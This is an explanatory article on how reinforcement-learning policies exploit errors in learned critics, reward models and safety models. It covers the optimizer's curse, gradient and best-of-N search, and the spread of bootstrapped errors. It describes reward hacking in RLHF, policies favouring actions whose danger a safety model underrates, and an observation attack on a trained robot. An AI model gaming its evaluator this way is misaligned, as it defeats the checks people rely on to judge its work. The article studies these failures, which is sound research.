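# How policies exploit learned value estimates, and what robust value estimation requires

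## Background: actors, critics and learned evaluators

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn more of a numerical reward. Many of its algorithms use two neural networks. The actor, or policy, chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward an action will bring in the long run. Training shifts the actor toward the actions that the critic scores highly. These scores are approximate and some are too high, so training also shifts the actor toward actions that the critic overrates.

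The same arrangement also appears outside robotics. AI companies train chatbots to score well on a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. Engineers can also train a safety model to predict danger and use it to keep a policy away from harmful actions. Critics, reward models and safety models are all *evaluators*, learned models whose scores a policy is trained to improve.

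### States, actions and value

Researchers often test actor-critic methods on *Walker2D*, the Farama Foundation's simulated two-legged robot. It has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, joined by six hinges. Every 0.008 seconds, the policy receives the robot's *state*, 17 numbers that give the height and tilt of the torso, the six joint angles and nine velocities. It responds with an *action*, which sets the torque on each hinge to any value between −1 and 1.

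The simulator then moves the robot and returns a *reward*. The reward for each step is 1 point for staying up, plus the robot's forward speed in metres per second, minus an effort penalty of 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques, which never exceeds 0.006. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, but ends early if the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2 metres or its tilt passes 1 radian, about 57 degrees.

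What matters to the robot's designers is the total over an episode, and the usual total is the *return*, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. Counting only the bonus for staying up, a robot that survives the whole episode collects a return of about 100, and one that falls after 50 steps collects about 39.5. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

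The *action-value function* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It depends on the policy as well as the action. For example, a long stride may have a high value under a policy that can recover its balance afterwards and a low value under one that can't. In a simulator, researchers can estimate this true value by running the policy many times. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes from states the robot had visited and averaged the discounted returns to compare with the critic's scores. A critic *overestimates* when its score exceeds the true value.

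Running 1,000 episodes for every decision would be hopelessly slow, so the critic relies on a shortcut. The return from now on equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state on. Writing s′ for the next state and a′ for the action the policy takes there, this gives the Bellman equation, which the true Q satisfies on average:

Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, a′)

### The actor-critic loop

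If the robot had only a handful of possible actions, it would need no actor. Q-learning, an older method, simply compares the scores of all the actions and picks the highest. The walker has infinitely many. Even a crude grid with three settings per hinge has 729 combinations, and ten settings per hinge make a million. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, got around the comparison by training a second network to output a high-scoring action directly. Their algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), learned more than 20 simulated physics tasks with the same settings throughout. It repeats four steps:

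1. The actor outputs torques for the current state, the algorithm adds some random noise so that the robot also tries other actions, and the robot moves. The algorithm stores the record (s, a, r, s′).
2. The algorithm draws a random batch of stored records. For each one it computes the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the actor's choice in s′, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target.
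3. It adjusts the actor so that, in the states of that batch, the actor's torques move in the direction that raises the critic's score.
4. It moves a slow copy of each network a little way toward the current version. The targets in step 2 come from these copies.

The critic's update is ordinary regression with one peculiarity, which some invented numbers bring out. Suppose the walker moves at 1.5 metres per second and so earns about 2.5 points on this step, and the critic scores the next state and action at 180. The target is 2.5 + 0.99 × 180 = 180.7. If the critic currently scores the present action at 176, the update closes part of the gap of 4.7. But of that target of 180.7, only 2.5 came from the simulator, and the rest is the critic's own estimate. This is *bootstrapping*: training a critic on targets that contain its own estimate of the next state's value. (When a step ends in a fall,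 there is no next state to value, and the target is the reward alone.)

The actor's update uses the critic in a different way. A neural network has a computable slope with respect to each of its inputs, and the torques are inputs to the critic. For the walker the slope consists of six numbers, one per hinge. If the score rises by 3 per unit of torque at the left knee and falls by 1 per unit at the right ankle, the update changes the actor's weights so that the first torque goes up and the second goes down. In symbols, the actor's weights θ move along the average of

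∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇_θ μ(s), evaluated at a = μ(s),

where μ(s) is the action the actor outputs. The first factor is the critic's slope, and the second describes how the output responds to the weights. With the exact Q in place of the learned one, this is the true gradient of the policy's performance. Nothing in the formula refers to a reward from the simulator, so a mistaken slope in the critic passes straight into the policy.

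Step 1 puts the records into a *replay buffer*, a store of fixed size that discards its oldest records when it is full. Lillicrap and colleagues used one because consecutive moments of a walk are very similar, and random batches from a large store give the networks more varied data. The buffer also lets the method learn *off-policy*, from actions that earlier versions of the actor took. This works because the record only has to supply s, a, r and s′, while the current policy supplies a′. The actor's update takes only the states from the buffer. In the generic version of the algorithm in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from stored data, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) warn against using the buffer's actions in this update. The critic therefore has to score torques that the robot may never have tried in that state.

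The slow copies in step 4 are *target networks*. Without them, every change to the critic would immediately change the targets it is trained to match. Each update sets the copy's weights to τ times the current weights plus 1 − τ times the copy's old ones. Fujimoto and colleagues used τ = 0.005, which moves the copy 0.5% of the way to the current weights each time. They also tested faster updates, including no delay at all, on Hopper, a one-legged relative of the walker. With a fixed policy, the critic's estimates converged at every update speed, though less smoothly without the delay. When the policy was also learning, fast-moving targets made the estimates diverge. The critic's instability in that experiment therefore came largely from the way the actor changed in response to the critic.

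A critic can be useful even when its estimates are inaccurate. Lillicrap and colleagues compared DDPG's value estimates with the robots' actual returns. The estimates were accurate on simple tasks and worse on harder ones, but the algorithm still learned good policies on the harder tasks. Fujimoto and colleagues measured how DDPG's estimates compared with true values on Hopper and the walker and found that it clearly overestimated them. They also proved that, under some assumptions, the actor's update causes this overestimation.

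The harm such errors do depends partly on whether the policy keeps acting during training. In *online* learning it does, and its actions produce new records. DDPG is both off-policy and online. In *offline* learning the algorithm receives a fixed set of records produced by some other policy (perhaps a human operator), and the new policy doesn't act until training is over. Levine and colleagues point out that setting the number of new steps to zero turns an online loop into an offline one. Offline learning is attractive where experiments are dangerous, and they give the example of medicine, where nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients but hospitals hold long records of past treatment. However, offline learning can't correct errors by trying the overrated actions. If the critic overrates a lunge during online learning, the robot will lunge, fall, and store the fall in the buffer,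 while an offline algorithm never gets that record.

### Reward models

The walker's reward is a formula, but no one has a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so developers learn the reward for such tasks from people. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) did not assume that the environment supplies a reward. Instead, a person compared short stretches of behaviour and indicated which was better, and the agent aimed to produce behaviour the person preferred while asking for as few comparisons as possible.

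Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became famous with ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems with known answers, where the reward need not come from a learned model.

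The usual way to fit a reward model goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it out as follows. An annotator sees a prompt x with two answers and picks a winner, y_w, over a loser, y_l. The reward model r gives each answer a score, and the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is

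σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If two responses have equal scores, the probability that an annotator prefers either one is 50 percent, and a lead of 2 points raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the model to maximize the probability of the annotators' actual choices. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt would not change these probabilities. A critic's score, by contrast, predicts a definite, measurable quantity.

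More importantly for what follows, a reward model does not bootstrap. Its targets are human choices, which stay the same however wrong the model is, so its errors don't feed back into its own training as a critic's can, though they do reach the policy. A common training method samples a group of answers to the same prompt from the current language model, scores each one, and subtracts the group's average from each score. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the update makes the last more probable and the first less probable, and leaves the middle two alone. This method searches by sampling and doesn't need the reward model's gradient, but it still favours whatever the reward model overrates. The objective usually also includes a penalty for moving far from a reference model, because the reward model learned from answers written by an earlier version of the policy. Ono and colleagues describe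 the failure that the penalty is meant to discourage, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls.

### Safety models

A safety model estimates the harm or danger of an action instead of its merit. For the walker, it might estimate the probability that the torso will drop below 0.8 metres or tilt past 1 radian within the next 100 steps, given the current state and a proposed action. For a chatbot, it might estimate the probability that an answer would help someone build a weapon. Developers can block any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold, or subtract the estimate from the reward as a penalty.

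Safety models can be trained with or without bootstrapping. Without it, one can label stored states by whether a fall followed within 100 steps and fit a classifier to the labels, which makes the safety model resemble a reward model. With bootstrapping, one can assign a cost of 1 to a fall and fit the expected future cost with a Bellman target, exactly as for a critic. A policy constrained by a safety model gains from actions whose danger the model underestimates. If the score measures safety instead of danger, the error to worry about is overestimation, as it is for critics and reward models.

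### Adversarial examples

The search for a network's mistakes has been studied most in image recognition. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately changed so slightly that a person would see no relevant difference, but a model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term for images found by optimizing the pixels to increase a classifier's error. Random changes are far less effective. Noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable left about half of them correctly classified, while optimized changes about a sixteenth as large left none. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that one step is often enough. Its method computes the slope of the classifier's error with respect to every pixel, then shifts each pixel by the same small amount in the direction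 that increases the error. One of the paper's digit classifiers got 89.4 percent of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. The paper explains that thousands of tiny changes, all pushing the output the same way, add up to a large one.

The actor's update is nearly the same calculation as an adversarial attack on an image classifier. Both follow the gradient of a network's output with respect to an input, which is torques for the actor and pixels for the attacker. No one intends the actor's update as an attack, but the actor is less constrained than the classical attacker. It repeats the step throughout training and can choose any torques in the permitted range, whereas the attacker must keep the change too small to notice.

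More than a decade of work on defences has reduced the problem but not removed it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 classifiers trained to resist such attacks. The most robust on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, correctly classified 93.6 percent of ordinary images but 75.28 percent under an attack that could change each pixel by at most about 3 percent of its range. Searching beyond small changes to existing images reveals other errors. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures matched a participant's choice 67.3 percent of the time on average, while participants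 matched each other 81.3 percent of the time.

These classifiers performed well on ordinary images, just as a critic can have a small average error on the records in its buffer. But a policy moves beyond ordinary inputs during training. The problem for critics, reward models and safety models is knowing when a high score still means a high value after a policy has searched for high scores.

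## How the actor finds the critic's errors

Suppose four actions are equally good for the walker, each with a true value of 100, and the critic's errors on them are +2, −1, +1 and −2. The average error is zero, but an optimizer that picks the highest score will choose the first action, with an estimate of 102, without any information about which scores are wrong. Overestimating an action makes it more likely to be chosen, so the chosen action's score tends to be too high even when the scores are not too high on average.

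### Picking the highest of many scores

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced failures of Q-learning to this effect. Q-learning trains on targets that contain the highest score among the next state's actions. If each score is the true value Q plus an error e that averages zero, then

E[maxₐ (Q(s, a) + eₐ)] ≥ maxₐ Q(s, a).

When n actions are equally good and each score's error is independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε, the highest score exceeds the true value by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With five actions and errors of up to 3 points, the average excess is 2 points, and it approaches 3 as the number of actions grows.

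The excess shrinks when one action is clearly better than the rest, and vanishes when the error ranges of the best two actions don't overlap. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected little of it in games, where few moves are good, and a lot in navigation, where many movements lead to places of about equal merit. The walker is closer to navigation, because changing one torque by a hundredth barely affects the return. Among such similar actions, the critic's errors can easily determine which one gets the highest estimate.

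Decision analysts call this effect the *optimizer's curse*, a name from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler on choosing between options by their estimated value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates it with a learner that has two options. One ends the episode with a reward of 0. The other leads to a state with many actions, each of which gives a random reward with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Ending the episode is better on average, but the learner may choose the other option because some action there has given high rewards so far. If it has tried ten of those actions once each, the highest reward it has seen will average about 1.4.

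Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the action with the highest score w and the truly best action b. Then

score(w) − value(w) ≥ score(w) − value(b) ≥ score(b) − value(b).

The left inequality holds because no action has a higher true value than b, and the right one because no action has a higher score than w. If the scores are correct on average, the last expression averages zero, so the winner's error is at least zero on average. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow any particular distribution.

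The winner's expected error grows with the number of candidates. Suppose all candidates have the same true value and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The winner's expected error is about 1.03 with 4 candidates, 1.77 with 16, 2.51 with 100 and 3.85 with 10,000. If the critic's errors instead have a standard deviation of 5 points, it overrates the winner by about 5 points on average with 4 candidates and about 19 with 10,000. The policy gains nothing from the longer search, since all the candidates are equally good. The expected error grows slowly because large errors are very rare under a normal distribution. If a critic makes large errors more often, a long search will find worse ones.

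Real candidates differ in value, which helps. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three candidates with evenly spaced true values and errors of standard deviation 1. With a spacing of 1, the highest score belongs to the best candidate 73 percent of the time and the winner's expected error is 0.54. With a spacing of 2, the figures are 92 percent and 0.21. (Their original paper had put the two errors at 0.22 and 0.05, so the curse fades more slowly than its first readers learned.)

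Shared errors also reduce the overestimate of the chosen option. In an example from the 2006 paper that Ben-Haim reprints, two equally good options each have a score that is too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one score is too high, and the optimizer will pick that option. If the errors always agree, the scores tie and the chosen option's average error is zero. A neural critic lies between these cases because its output varies continuously, so nearby torques receive nearly the same error. The million combinations of ten torque settings per hinge therefore provide far fewer than a million independent errors, and the overestimate depends on how many regions with separate errors the search can reach.

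### Following the slope

DDPG's actor shifts its action slightly in whatever direction raises the critic's score, rather than comparing a list of candidates, so it is less obvious that it selects for errors. A first reason to expect this is that almost any imperfect way of valuing policies contains something to exploit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers two ways of valuing policies that are not equivalent, such as the true reward and a learned one. If the available policies include every small variation of at least one policy, the two valuations will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The proof compares the gradients of the two valuations at each policy. Where they point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. They must differ in direction somewhere, because otherwise the two valuations would be equivalent.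 The theorem doesn't give the size of the reversal or show that an optimizer will reach it.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved a more specific result about the actor's update by comparing two updates of the same length from the same starting actor. One follows the slope of the learned critic and produces an actor π_learned. The other follows the slope of the true value function, which is unknown in practice, and produces π_true.

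1. The slope is the direction of fastest increase. If the step is short enough, the critic therefore scores π_learned at least as high as π_true.
2. For the same reason, the true value of π_true is at least as high as that of π_learned.
3. Assume that the critic does not underestimate π_true on average.
4. Joining these statements gives

critic(π_learned) ≥ critic(π_true) ≥ value(π_true) ≥ value(π_learned).

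The two ends of the chain show that the critic's average score for the updated actor is at least the actor's true value, which here means the return from taking the new action once and then following the old policy.

An example with invented numbers shows where the gap comes from. Suppose the critic's score and the true value are both 100 at the current torques. The true value rises by 3 per unit of torque at the left knee and doesn't depend on the right ankle. The critic has the correct slope for the knee but wrongly predicts a rise of 4 per unit of torque at the ankle. A step of length 0.1 along the true slope changes only the knee torque and raises both the score and the true value to 100.3. A step of the same length along the critic's slope adds 0.06 at the knee and 0.08 at the ankle. This raises the score to 100.5 but the true value to only 100.18. The ankle torque, which the critic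 was wrong about, changed more than the knee torque because the critic's slope was steeper there.

The proof covers one short step and assumes updates of equal length, whereas DDPG takes longer steps where the slope is steeper. For such steps, Fujimoto and colleagues need a stricter assumption, that the critic is right on average for all actors on the way from the current one toward π_true. The example satisfies this assumption. Assumption 3 is the most instructive condition, because a critic can misdirect an actor without overestimating anything. If we subtract 1 from every score in the example, the critic gives the new actor 99.5, which is an underestimate. But the slope hasn't changed, so the actor takes the same step and still gains 0.18 instead of 0.3. For the same reason, a critic that overrates every action by the same amount does the actor no harm.

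Fujimoto and colleagues measured overestimation on Hopper and Walker2d that fits this argument. Their plots average the value estimates over 10,000 states during a million steps of training. The plots show the total error but don't isolate the actor's part in it, because a small excess from each update can also build up through bootstrapping. Using the lower of two critics' scores in the targets greatly reduced the overestimation.

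### The actor and the adversarial attacker

The actor's update uses nearly the same calculation as an adversarial attack, but the slope it follows has two parts:

slope of the score = slope of the true value + slope of the error.

When an attacker alters a photograph of a dog too slightly for a person to notice, the correct label is still "dog", so any change in the predicted label is an error. An actor that raises the critic's score, by contrast, may also be making the robot walk better. The slope it follows is the slope of the true value plus the slope of the critic's error. Early in training, when the robot falls over at once, the true value's slope can be large. It shrinks near a good policy and is zero at a peak of the true value, where any remaining slope is due to error.

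An attacker can use the same two networks to make a trained robot perform worse. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests such attacks on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The attack computes the critic's slope with respect to the action and passes it back through the actor to the robot's observation. It then changes the observation, within a limit, in the direction that most lowers the expected return. DDPG's training passes the same slope back to the actor's weights instead, and changes them to raise the critic's score.

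Unlike an attack, DDPG's update does not limit the size of the change to the action. If all six torques go from one end of their range to the other, the action moves a distance of 4.9, about 49 times the step in the example above.

The actor also uses one set of weights for all states, while an attacker can compute a separate change for each image. A weight change that exploits an error in one state alters the actions in other states, and each update averages over a batch of states, so errors that push the weights in different directions partly cancel. But if the critic overestimates the value of extra torque at the left knee whenever the left foot is on the ground, that error pushes the weights the same way in a large share of the batch, and the effects add up. Actors are therefore better at finding systematic errors than isolated ones, whereas a search that starts afresh in every state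 isn't limited in this way.

The critic is also retrained on every batch, whereas the classifier in a standard adversarial attack stays fixed. Exploiting the critic's errors raises its score, as does real progress. The actor's update wasn't designed to look for errors, so it doesn't distinguish between the two.

*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of computing the critic's slope to guide a policy on 20 simulated tasks. The paper used *flow policies*, which start from random numbers and refine them into an action over several steps. The policies had learned only to imitate recorded behaviour, and at run time the critic's slope nudged each refinement toward a higher score. Variants that reached higher scores generally performed better. The exception took the slope at the half-refined action, a mixture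 of action and noise that the critic had never received in training. It reached higher scores than any other gradient method but performed poorly. The paper found that this variant was exploiting the critic through out-of-distribution actions.

### Exact maximization

The amount of error a search can find depends on its *search set*, which is all the actions it can reach and compare, and its *optimization strength*, which is how thoroughly it searches them. A gradient step searches only the immediate surroundings of the current action. *Best-of-N* draws N actions from a policy and executes the one with the highest score. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of actions, keeps the best few, draws a new batch around them and repeats. Exact maximization returns an action and a proof that no permitted action scores higher.

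*CAQL* (Ryu, Chow and colleagues, 2019) maximized the critic exactly and often got better policies, even though the selection argument implies that exact maximization should be the most dangerous of these methods. Its critics used ReLUs, a common kind of unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function and easy to maximize. *CAQL* gives each unit a yes-or-no variable and passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which rules out large groups of patterns without trying each one. Even so, *CAQL* kept the critic tiny, with layers of 32 and 16 units, which already allow about 280 trillion patterns. It also shortened episodes from 1,000 steps to 200 and, on the harder robots, narrowed the range of permitted actions.

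Ryu and colleagues compared exact maximization with gradient ascent and the cross-entropy method inside the same algorithm. These are some of the average returns, with the best settings for each method:

| Robot and action range | Exact | Gradient ascent | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ±1 | 460 | 428 | 417 |
| HalfCheetah, ±0.25 | 395 | 337 | 339 |
| Ant, ±0.1 | 402 | 406 | 378 |
| Ant, ±0.25 | 413 | 443 | 451 |
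| Humanoid, ±0.1 | 406 | 432 | 397 |
| Humanoid, ±0.25 | 460 | 623 | 530 |

Individual rows are weak evidence because results varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation for exact maximization on Hopper was 145). Exact maximization's advantage on Hopper is more convincing over all 320 runs, which covered 32 combinations of settings. It averaged 352 over those runs, against 252 for gradient ascent and 242 for the cross-entropy method.

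The most likely reason exact maximization could help is that CAQL learned online, so when it tried an overrated action, the resulting data lowered that action's score. A thorough search may speed this up by finding overrated actions sooner. This explanation is an inference from how the algorithm works, and two other design features probably helped. When CAQL computed training targets, one network picked the maximizing action and a slowly updated copy scored it, so the same error was less likely to both select an action and inflate its score. The tested robots also took their actions from a separate actor network trained to approximate the maximizer, so the exact search affected their behaviour only through training.

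New data can correct a critic's errors only if the network can represent the correct values. Ryu and colleagues suspect that their small critic couldn't represent the values of Ant and Humanoid accurately, and that finding the exact maximum of an inaccurate function then hindered learning. The size of the action range also seems to matter. On both robots, exact maximization performed close to gradient ascent when the range was narrow and fell further behind when it was wide.

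Another of their experiments varied the strength of the search. Gradient ascent normally ran for 200 steps per action. A modified version stopped earlier when the critic was fitting its targets badly, and searched more finely as the fit improved. The aim was to reduce computing time, but on Hopper the return also rose, from 371 to 460, with about 60 steps per search. A one-step search gave 360. On Humanoid the modification made no difference to the return, so the benefit isn't general.

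### Best-of-N with a fixed critic

A strong search against a fixed critic doesn't always fail, so online correction can't be the full explanation. On 20 offline tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that best-of-4 did worse than their gradient method and best-of-16 did slightly better. More search helped even though the critics, which had learned from datasets of 100 million steps, got no new data to correct them.

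*Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026) reports a far worse outcome. The policy was MolmoAct2, a large robot-control model that receives camera images and a written instruction and, in this experiment, produced movements in *chunks* of ten. It was tested on LIBERO-Pro, a set of 40 simulated manipulation tasks in four suites, each under five visual conditions. For every task, the researchers trained a critic made up of ten networks on recorded runs of the policy. The critic's score was the networks' average minus half their standard deviation, so it already penalized chunks on which they disagreed. Best-of-N drew N chunks from the unmodified policy, executed the one with the highest score, and repeated this for the next chunk.

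On its own the policy succeeded in 75.0 percent of runs. With best-of-4 it succeeded in 4.3 percent. Larger searches did worse still. The lead in the table is the winner's score minus the average score of the candidates, which is how much better the chosen chunk appeared to be:

| Suite | Policy alone | Best-of-4 | Best-of-8 | Best-of-16 | Winner's lead (N = 4, 8, 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.224, 0.344, 0.446 |
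| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.218, 0.309, 0.359 |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.253, 0.363, 0.438 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.105, 0.137, 0.166 |

Kim and colleagues treat a growing lead combined with falling success as the signature of over-optimization. The growing lead is weak evidence by itself. For normally distributed scores, going from 4 candidates to 16 multiplies the winner's expected lead by 1.7 whether the scores are right or wrong, and the leads in the table grow by factors of 1.6 to 2.0. The success rate is stronger evidence. If the scores had been unrelated to the quality of the chunks, best-of-4 would have picked one of the policy's own chunks at random, and success would have stayed near 75 percent. That would have been the ordinary optimizer's curse, in which the chosen option has a high estimate and an average result. Success instead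 fell to 4.3 percent, so the scores must have favoured chunks that were worse than average, unless something was wrong with the scoring. Kim and colleagues checked the scoring and found that the critic was the same one their other methods used, the ranking was not reversed, and the candidates were independent samples.

Their explanation is that best-of-N favours chunks that the policy rarely produces, for which the critic had little data and some scores were much too high. A rough calculation shows that a few disastrous picks can't account for the result. Suppose each chunk carries the same small risk of ruining the run and nothing else matters. In the standard visual condition, the policy alone succeeds in 97.2 percent of runs. With four chunks drawn at every decision, the chance that a run includes no ruinous chunk is 0.972⁴, or 89 percent. Even the worst possible critic could do no damage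 in those runs, so best-of-4 should succeed at least 89 percent of the time, but it succeeded in only 8.2 percent of runs. Unless the checks missed a fault, the harm must have accumulated, with individually survivable chunks leading the arm into situations that the policy alone seldom reached.

The same procedure was harmless with two other models. Best-of-N raised average success from 67.9 to 68.4 percent with SmolVLA, a smaller model, on the original LIBERO tasks, and from 44.0 to 45.6 percent with π0.5 on the kitchen benchmark RoboCasa. It is unclear why only MolmoAct2 collapsed. Before running the LIBERO comparison, Kim and colleagues had confirmed that their critics gave higher values to successful runs than to failed ones, and that the values rose as a task progressed. This check shows that a critic's values can separate promising situations from hopeless ones. But best-of-N depends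 on how the critic ranks several chunks in the same situation, where the true differences may be much smaller than the critic's errors.

Small gradient corrections with the same critics did not cause this damage. Three methods that nudged MolmoAct2's action chunks along the critic's gradient, including the one from Zhou and colleagues, succeeded in 76.0 to 76.2 percent of runs, about a percentage point more than the policy alone. Kim and colleagues argue that these corrections stay close to what the policy would have done, where the critic has enough data. Part of the gain may come from selection, because they chose the correction strength by its success rate on the same suite. When they chose it on all tasks but one and tested it on the task left out, their method averaged 75.3 percent and that of Zhou and colleagues averaged 75.8 percent.

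With SmolVLA on LIBERO, the new method and Zhou and colleagues' method both raised average success from 67.9 to about 71 percent, while the third gradient method reached only 68.5 percent. On a physical robot arm, with critics trained on the arm's own runs, the policy alone succeeded in 66.7 percent of 75 trials, Zhou and colleagues' method in 68.0 percent, and the new method in 84.0 percent. Kim and colleagues didn't try best-of-N on the arm.

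## How errors spread through training, and when new data corrects them

When the actor settles on an overrated action, the error spreads to other scores because the critic's targets include its own estimates. If the critic overrates a lunge by 20 points, every record that ends where the actor would lunge gets a target that is 19.8 points too high. Records one step earlier get targets that are 19.6 points too high, and so on back through the walk.

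### How small errors add up

Fujimoto and colleagues worked out what a critic learns if its scores never quite match their targets. Let δ be the amount by which a score falls short of its target:

Q(s₀, a₀) = r₀ + γQ(s₁, a₁) − δ₀

The next score obeys the same equation with its own shortfall, δ₁. Substituting it, then the one after it, and so on gives

Q(s₀, a₀) = (r₀ − δ₀) + γ(r₁ − δ₁) + γ²(r₂ − δ₂) + …,

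averaged over possible futures. The critic's estimate is therefore the expected return minus the discounted sum of all the shortfalls along the way. Where a score exceeds its target, δ is negative and the estimate goes up.

Suppose every score is 0.1 points above its target. With γ = 0.99, the total error is

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

For a walker that earns 2.5 points per step, an error of 0.1 points grows to 10 points, the value of four steps. The error does no harm if all actions share it. But if one of two equally good gaits passes through states with this error and the other doesn't, its estimated value will be 10 points higher and the actor will move toward it.

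Errors that vary randomly around zero do much less damage. In a deterministic simulator, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 have a total with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. But the actor tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated, so the errors along its path tend to be positive.

One remedy is to bootstrap less often. An *n-step* target adds up n recorded rewards before it uses the critic's estimate. With n = 10, the error in the example falls from 10 to about 1.05, provided each target still contributes 0.1. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compared one-step and n-step versions of deep Q-learning offline. The one-step critics had larger errors, and tuning their settings did not fix their poor performance on long tasks. The drawback of n-step targets is that the recorded rewards depend on actions an older policy chose, so a ten-step target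 partly measures that policy. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) lists several corrections for this, including one that stops adding recorded rewards where the recorded action differs from the one the critic rates highest.

### The loop between actor and critic

The sum above treats the errors as fixed. In training, an error can also enlarge itself:

1. The critic overrates a lunge in some state, and the actor's update moves toward the lunge.
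2. The target for the step leading into that state copies the lunge's score, discounted by γ.
3. The critic raises its score for that earlier step. Because all its scores depend on the same weights, scores for similar inputs change too, and the lunge's own score may rise.
4. The target is now higher still, and the actor has more reason to lunge.

The replay buffer may contain no data to correct these errors, because the current policy may choose actions that the buffer does not include. Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) point out in *MAD-TD* that the critic then uses its value estimates for these actions in its training targets, though it never trains on those actions directly. Fujimoto and colleagues note that underestimates spread less than overestimates, because the policy avoids actions the critic underrates, so their values stay out of the targets.

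Voelcker and colleagues measured the critic's error on a simulated dog learning to walk. Their critic already had normalized layers and used the lower of two scores in its targets. They set aside about 5 percent of the records, returned the simulator to each of those states, and ran the current policy's action to see what it led to. The critic's error was larger on the set-aside records than on its training data, and larger still on the current policy's actions. Overestimation also grew when they raised the number of updates per new simulator step from 1 to 8 and 16.

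Unfamiliar actions do more harm the more often the targets use them. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested soft actor-critic (SAC), whose actor draws its actions at random and earns a bonus for variety, on a toy problem. The buffer held only actions between −3 and 0, but the problem also offered a reward outside this range. When the actor sampled from a narrow range, it learned the right behaviour even though the critic was badly wrong elsewhere. When it sampled more widely, the critic's bad estimates entered the targets and the critic's values diverged.

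### When trying an action corrects its score

Online learning can correct overestimates because the policy tries the overrated actions and their results lower the scores. If the walking robot tries a lunge scored at 200 and falls at once, the new target is perhaps 2, and a few updates will lower the score sharply. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, add that overestimates can even be useful, since they lead the robot to places it hasn't explored.

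New data is less effective at correcting errors when the consequences come later. If the walker survives the lunge but lands off balance and falls 30 steps afterwards, the recorded transition has an ordinary reward and a next state that the critic may also overestimate. Repeating the lunge doesn't help until the critic has learned that the off-balance states are bad, and with one-step targets the lower value estimates spread back from the fall one step at a time.

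In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call the correction of value errors by new data *corrective feedback*, and show that bootstrapping can prevent it even in online training. Their simplest example is a tree of seven states with rewards only at the four leaves. Every episode starts at the root, but only some episodes reach any given leaf. The critic therefore trains most on states with wrong targets and least on the states whose values would correct those targets. Different states also share features, so a bad update for one state can make a correct value estimate for another wrong.

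In larger test problems, Kumar and colleagues compared how often the policy visited each state with how the error there changed. With true values as targets, more frequent visits were associated with falling error until the critic converged, but with bootstrapped targets they were associated with rising error for long stretches. They also proved that, on some problems of depth H, the number of updates needed grows at least in proportion to γ⁻ᴴ. This factor is only 2.7 when γ = 0.99 and the depth is 100, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof for tasks like the walker.

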